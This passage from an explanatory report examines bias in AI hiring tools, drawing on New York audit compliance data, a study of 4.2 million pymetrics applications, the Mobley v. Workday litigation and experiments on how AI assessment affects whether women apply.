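The lower limit assumes that the applicants of unknown sex were all women whom the tool rejected, and the upper limit assumes that they were all women whom it selected. Suppose a tool selected 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, and another 250 applicants did not state their sex. The published impact ratio for women would be 0.9, but their true selection rate could be anywhere from 36 percent (450 ÷ 1,250) to 56 percent (700 ÷ 1,250). If men's rate stays at 50 percent, the ratio could be from 0.72 to 1.12.

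On this calculation, 70 percent of the impact ratios for all the groups in the audits, including racial groups, could fall below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure was 28 percent.

Some audits provide little information about the employer that posted them. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers and different kinds of job, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies appear to have posted results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue. When there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data. At least one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, so its results could not show anything about the tool.

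### How well employers comply

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent of them use software to track applicants. An earlier search, described in *Null Compliance* (2024), had found 13 different audit reports. Because employers can decide for themselves whether a tool is covered, an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the company has broken the law. The published audits may also be skewed towards good results, since an employer that expects a bad one has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt.

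In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about automated hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

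### Four million applications screened by pymetrics

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software assessed applicants for 156 employers. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

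The software assessed applicants using 12 or 16 short online games instead of resumes. The games were designed to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a program to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees in the job from those of random people in its database. The program gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5, who were 58 percent of applicants for the average position. This method could reproduce an imbalance in the existing workforce, much as Amazon's system may have done, but pymetrics tried to remove bias from each program before using it.

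Researchers from pymetrics had earlier pooled all the applications and found no impact ratio below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues got a similar result from the pooled data, then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if its impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests. They left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their demographic group.

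| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 55.1% | 17 (1.75%) | 0.56% |
| Men | 55.7% | 1 (0.10%) | 0.02% |
| Black applicants | 52.5% | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian applicants | 53.3% | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| White applicants | 58.3% | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The pooled figures hid the racial disparities because most positions had no large gap, and opposite gaps can cancel out. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors test each position separately, and point out that New York's guidance appears to tell them to pool the data.

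For gender, testing each position made much less difference. Large gaps were rare, but 17 of the 18 were against women. Women sent 4,825 applications to those 17 positions, and 1,218 more of these applications would have succeeded if women had had the same success rate as men, an average gap of about 25 percentage points.

Smaller gaps, such as the 4.8 points in the Bocconi simulation, would not show up in these counts, because the impact ratio would stay well above 0.8 at pymetrics's recommendation rates. Bommasani and colleagues also don't break down the gender results by occupation, so we can't tell from the study whether the direction of the gaps followed the gender mix of the job. Gender was missing for 52 percent of applicants.

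The records show outcomes for real people, not the effect of changing an applicant's gender. Men and women may have played the games differently, and the researchers had no independent measure of who would have done the job well. The results also may not apply to software that reads resumes.

The study offers rare evidence of what happens when many employers use one vendor. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in the applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to large employers. The vendor reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so someone who played badly once could lose the chance at several jobs. The researchers do not report whether this happened more often to women.

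### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies recruitment software as high-risk, which places extra duties on the companies that supply and use it. The category includes systems used "to place targeted job advertisements, to analyse and filter job applications". It is unclear from this wording whether "place" includes a platform's choice of who sees an ad, which was the issue in the Dutch and French decisions on Meta.

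Bommasani and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, the date in the Act's original timetable. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday in a California federal court in 2023, alleging that its screening software discriminated against him and other applicants by race, age and disability. Workday sells the software but does not make the hires, so the court first had to decide whether it could be sued. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be its customers' "agent", because they had plausibly given it the job of rejecting and advancing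 applicants.

In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. The case did not yet include a sex discrimination claim. That November, Mobley asked to add three plaintiffs and new claims, including sex discrimination under Title VII and California's employment law, and the court agreed, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026).

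Workday then asked the court to dismiss parts of the enlarged complaint. In an earlier ruling, reported by HR Dive, Lin held that federal age-discrimination law protects job applicants. She dismissed certain California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim but let the plaintiffs correct them. On 22 June 2026, she allowed the corrected California claims to proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran the software from its headquarters in the state. Maatman and colleagues warn that vendors based in California may therefore face claims under state law from applicants who live elsewhere. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, which the plaintiff had added without the court's permission.

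Sex discrimination is therefore now part of the case, but nobody has proved it. When a company asks a court to dismiss a complaint, it argues that the plaintiffs would have no case even if everything they said were true, as HRExaminer's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* explains. The court has so far decided which claims can continue, but not whether Workday's software rejects more women than men. In July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

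The plaintiffs rely largely on disparate impact, a legal theory that does not require proof of motive. A 2025 executive order put that theory under federal scrutiny, and Bommasani and colleagues consider the order's effect on future employment law unclear.

### When applicants know that AI will assess them

Screening software can also affect the gender mix by changing who applies. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, tested this by advertising a real web developer job in the United States. About three-quarters of the 726 people who expressed interest were men. Everyone received the same five written interview questions, but the researchers randomly told some that AI software would assess their answers and others that a hiring team would.

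About 69 percent of women finished the application if they expected AI to assess it, compared with 52 percent if they did not. Among men, the figures were about 48 percent and 60 percent. Women made up 29 percent of those who finished in the AI group and 22 percent in the other group, although this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.11).

In a separate survey of 129 American technology workers, women were 12 percentage points more likely to expect bias from a hiring team than from AI. This may explain why more women finished, but Avery and colleagues consider the evidence suggestive.

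### When evaluators see an AI score

In the second experiment, 507 people who worked in technology, most of them with hiring experience, each rated two male and two female applicants from 0 to 100. The group that saw the applicants' first names rated men 2.9 points higher on average. The gap disappeared in the group that didn't see the names, which suggests that gender had caused it. A third group saw the names and a score from a commercial AI tool, which had rated men and women about equally. This group rated men only 1.07 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

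That does not establish that the AI score reduced the average gap. The difference between the gaps in the two groups that saw names was not significant (*p* = 0.22). The evidence was stronger at the 90th percentile, where the gap changed by 6.6 points in women's favour (*p* = 0.02). That result may matter more than the average, because an employer with many applicants mostly chooses from the top.

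Seeing the software's much lower scores reduced evaluators' average rating from 73 to 56. But they did not simply copy the software, since only 8 percent of their ratings were within 5 points of its score.

### How biased the tool would have to be

Avery and colleagues combined the two experiments to estimate the gender mix at each rating level. At the 90th percentile, women's share was 7.7 percentage points higher when both stages used AI than when neither did. They then recalculated the result for tools increasingly biased against women.

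With a 25 percent bias, women's share fell below its level without AI only at the very top of the ratings. Even with a 100 percent bias, women's share in the middle of the ratings stayed higher than without AI, because so many more women had finished their applications.

This calculation measures women's share of the strongest candidates, not a woman's chance of success. Suppose that when people assess applicants, 100 men and 24 women apply, and the employer shortlists a quarter of each group. The shortlist has 25 men and 6 women, so 19 percent are women. With AI assessment, 80 men and 35 women apply, and a biased tool shortlists 25 percent of the men but only 20 percent of the women. The shortlist now has 20 men and 7 women, so women's share has risen to 26 percent. But a woman's chance of being shortlisted has fallen from 25 to 20 percent, while a man's is still 25 percent.

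The calculation also assumes that neither applicants nor evaluators react to the bias. Applicants might not know about it at first, but they could learn of it from a lawsuit or news report. Ip (2025), cited in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* by Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), found that awareness of possible gender bias in an algorithm deterred qualified women from applying.

### An experiment in which AI deterred both sexes

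Irlenbusch and colleagues found that AI assessment made women less willing to apply. They recruited 1,191 people in the United Kingdom for an online experiment. Participants did simple sums, then wrote a short application about their motivation, strategy and performance. They could take a guaranteed £4 or apply for a "job" that paid £16 to the highest-rated of four candidates and nothing to the others. Someone indifferent to risk should therefore apply if they think they have more than a 25 percent chance of coming first.

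Each participant made this choice four times, once for each way of scoring the applications:

| Who gave the final score | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 33.39% | 33.11% |
| A person who had seen GPT-4o's score | 31.02% | 32.44% |
| GPT-4o, after seeing a person's score | 29.83% | 30.95% |
| GPT-4o | 28.81% | 29.95% |

Between the first and last rows, applications fell by 4.58 points among women and 3.16 among men. Irlenbusch and colleagues conclude that AI deterred women more, but a rough calculation from their *p*-values suggests that the 1.4-point difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that AI deterred both sexes is stronger.

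Most of the decline came from people who had earlier avoided competing against others for higher pay in the arithmetic task. Among them, the decline was about 4 points for women and 4.5 for men. The women in this group received the strongest ratings from GPT-4o, so some gave up a good chance of winning. The researchers say that these women applied least often, but their figures show that the men in the group applied even less often (16 percent, compared with 19 percent of the women). Hiding applicants' gender from the evaluators did not significantly change either sex's willingness to apply.

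The two studies differ in ways that could explain why women reacted differently. Avery and colleagues studied people seeking work in a male-dominated industry, where women may have had more reason to fear human bias. They also ran their experiments before the release of ChatGPT, and each applicant heard about only one kind of assessment. The British participants compared all four kinds and were competing for a small payment in a general online study. Irlenbusch and colleagues add that the American applicants may also have drawn other conclusions about the employer from its use of AI. The American experiment is closer to the situation of a woman considering a real technology job, but its applicants made their decisions in the winter of 2021–22, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.
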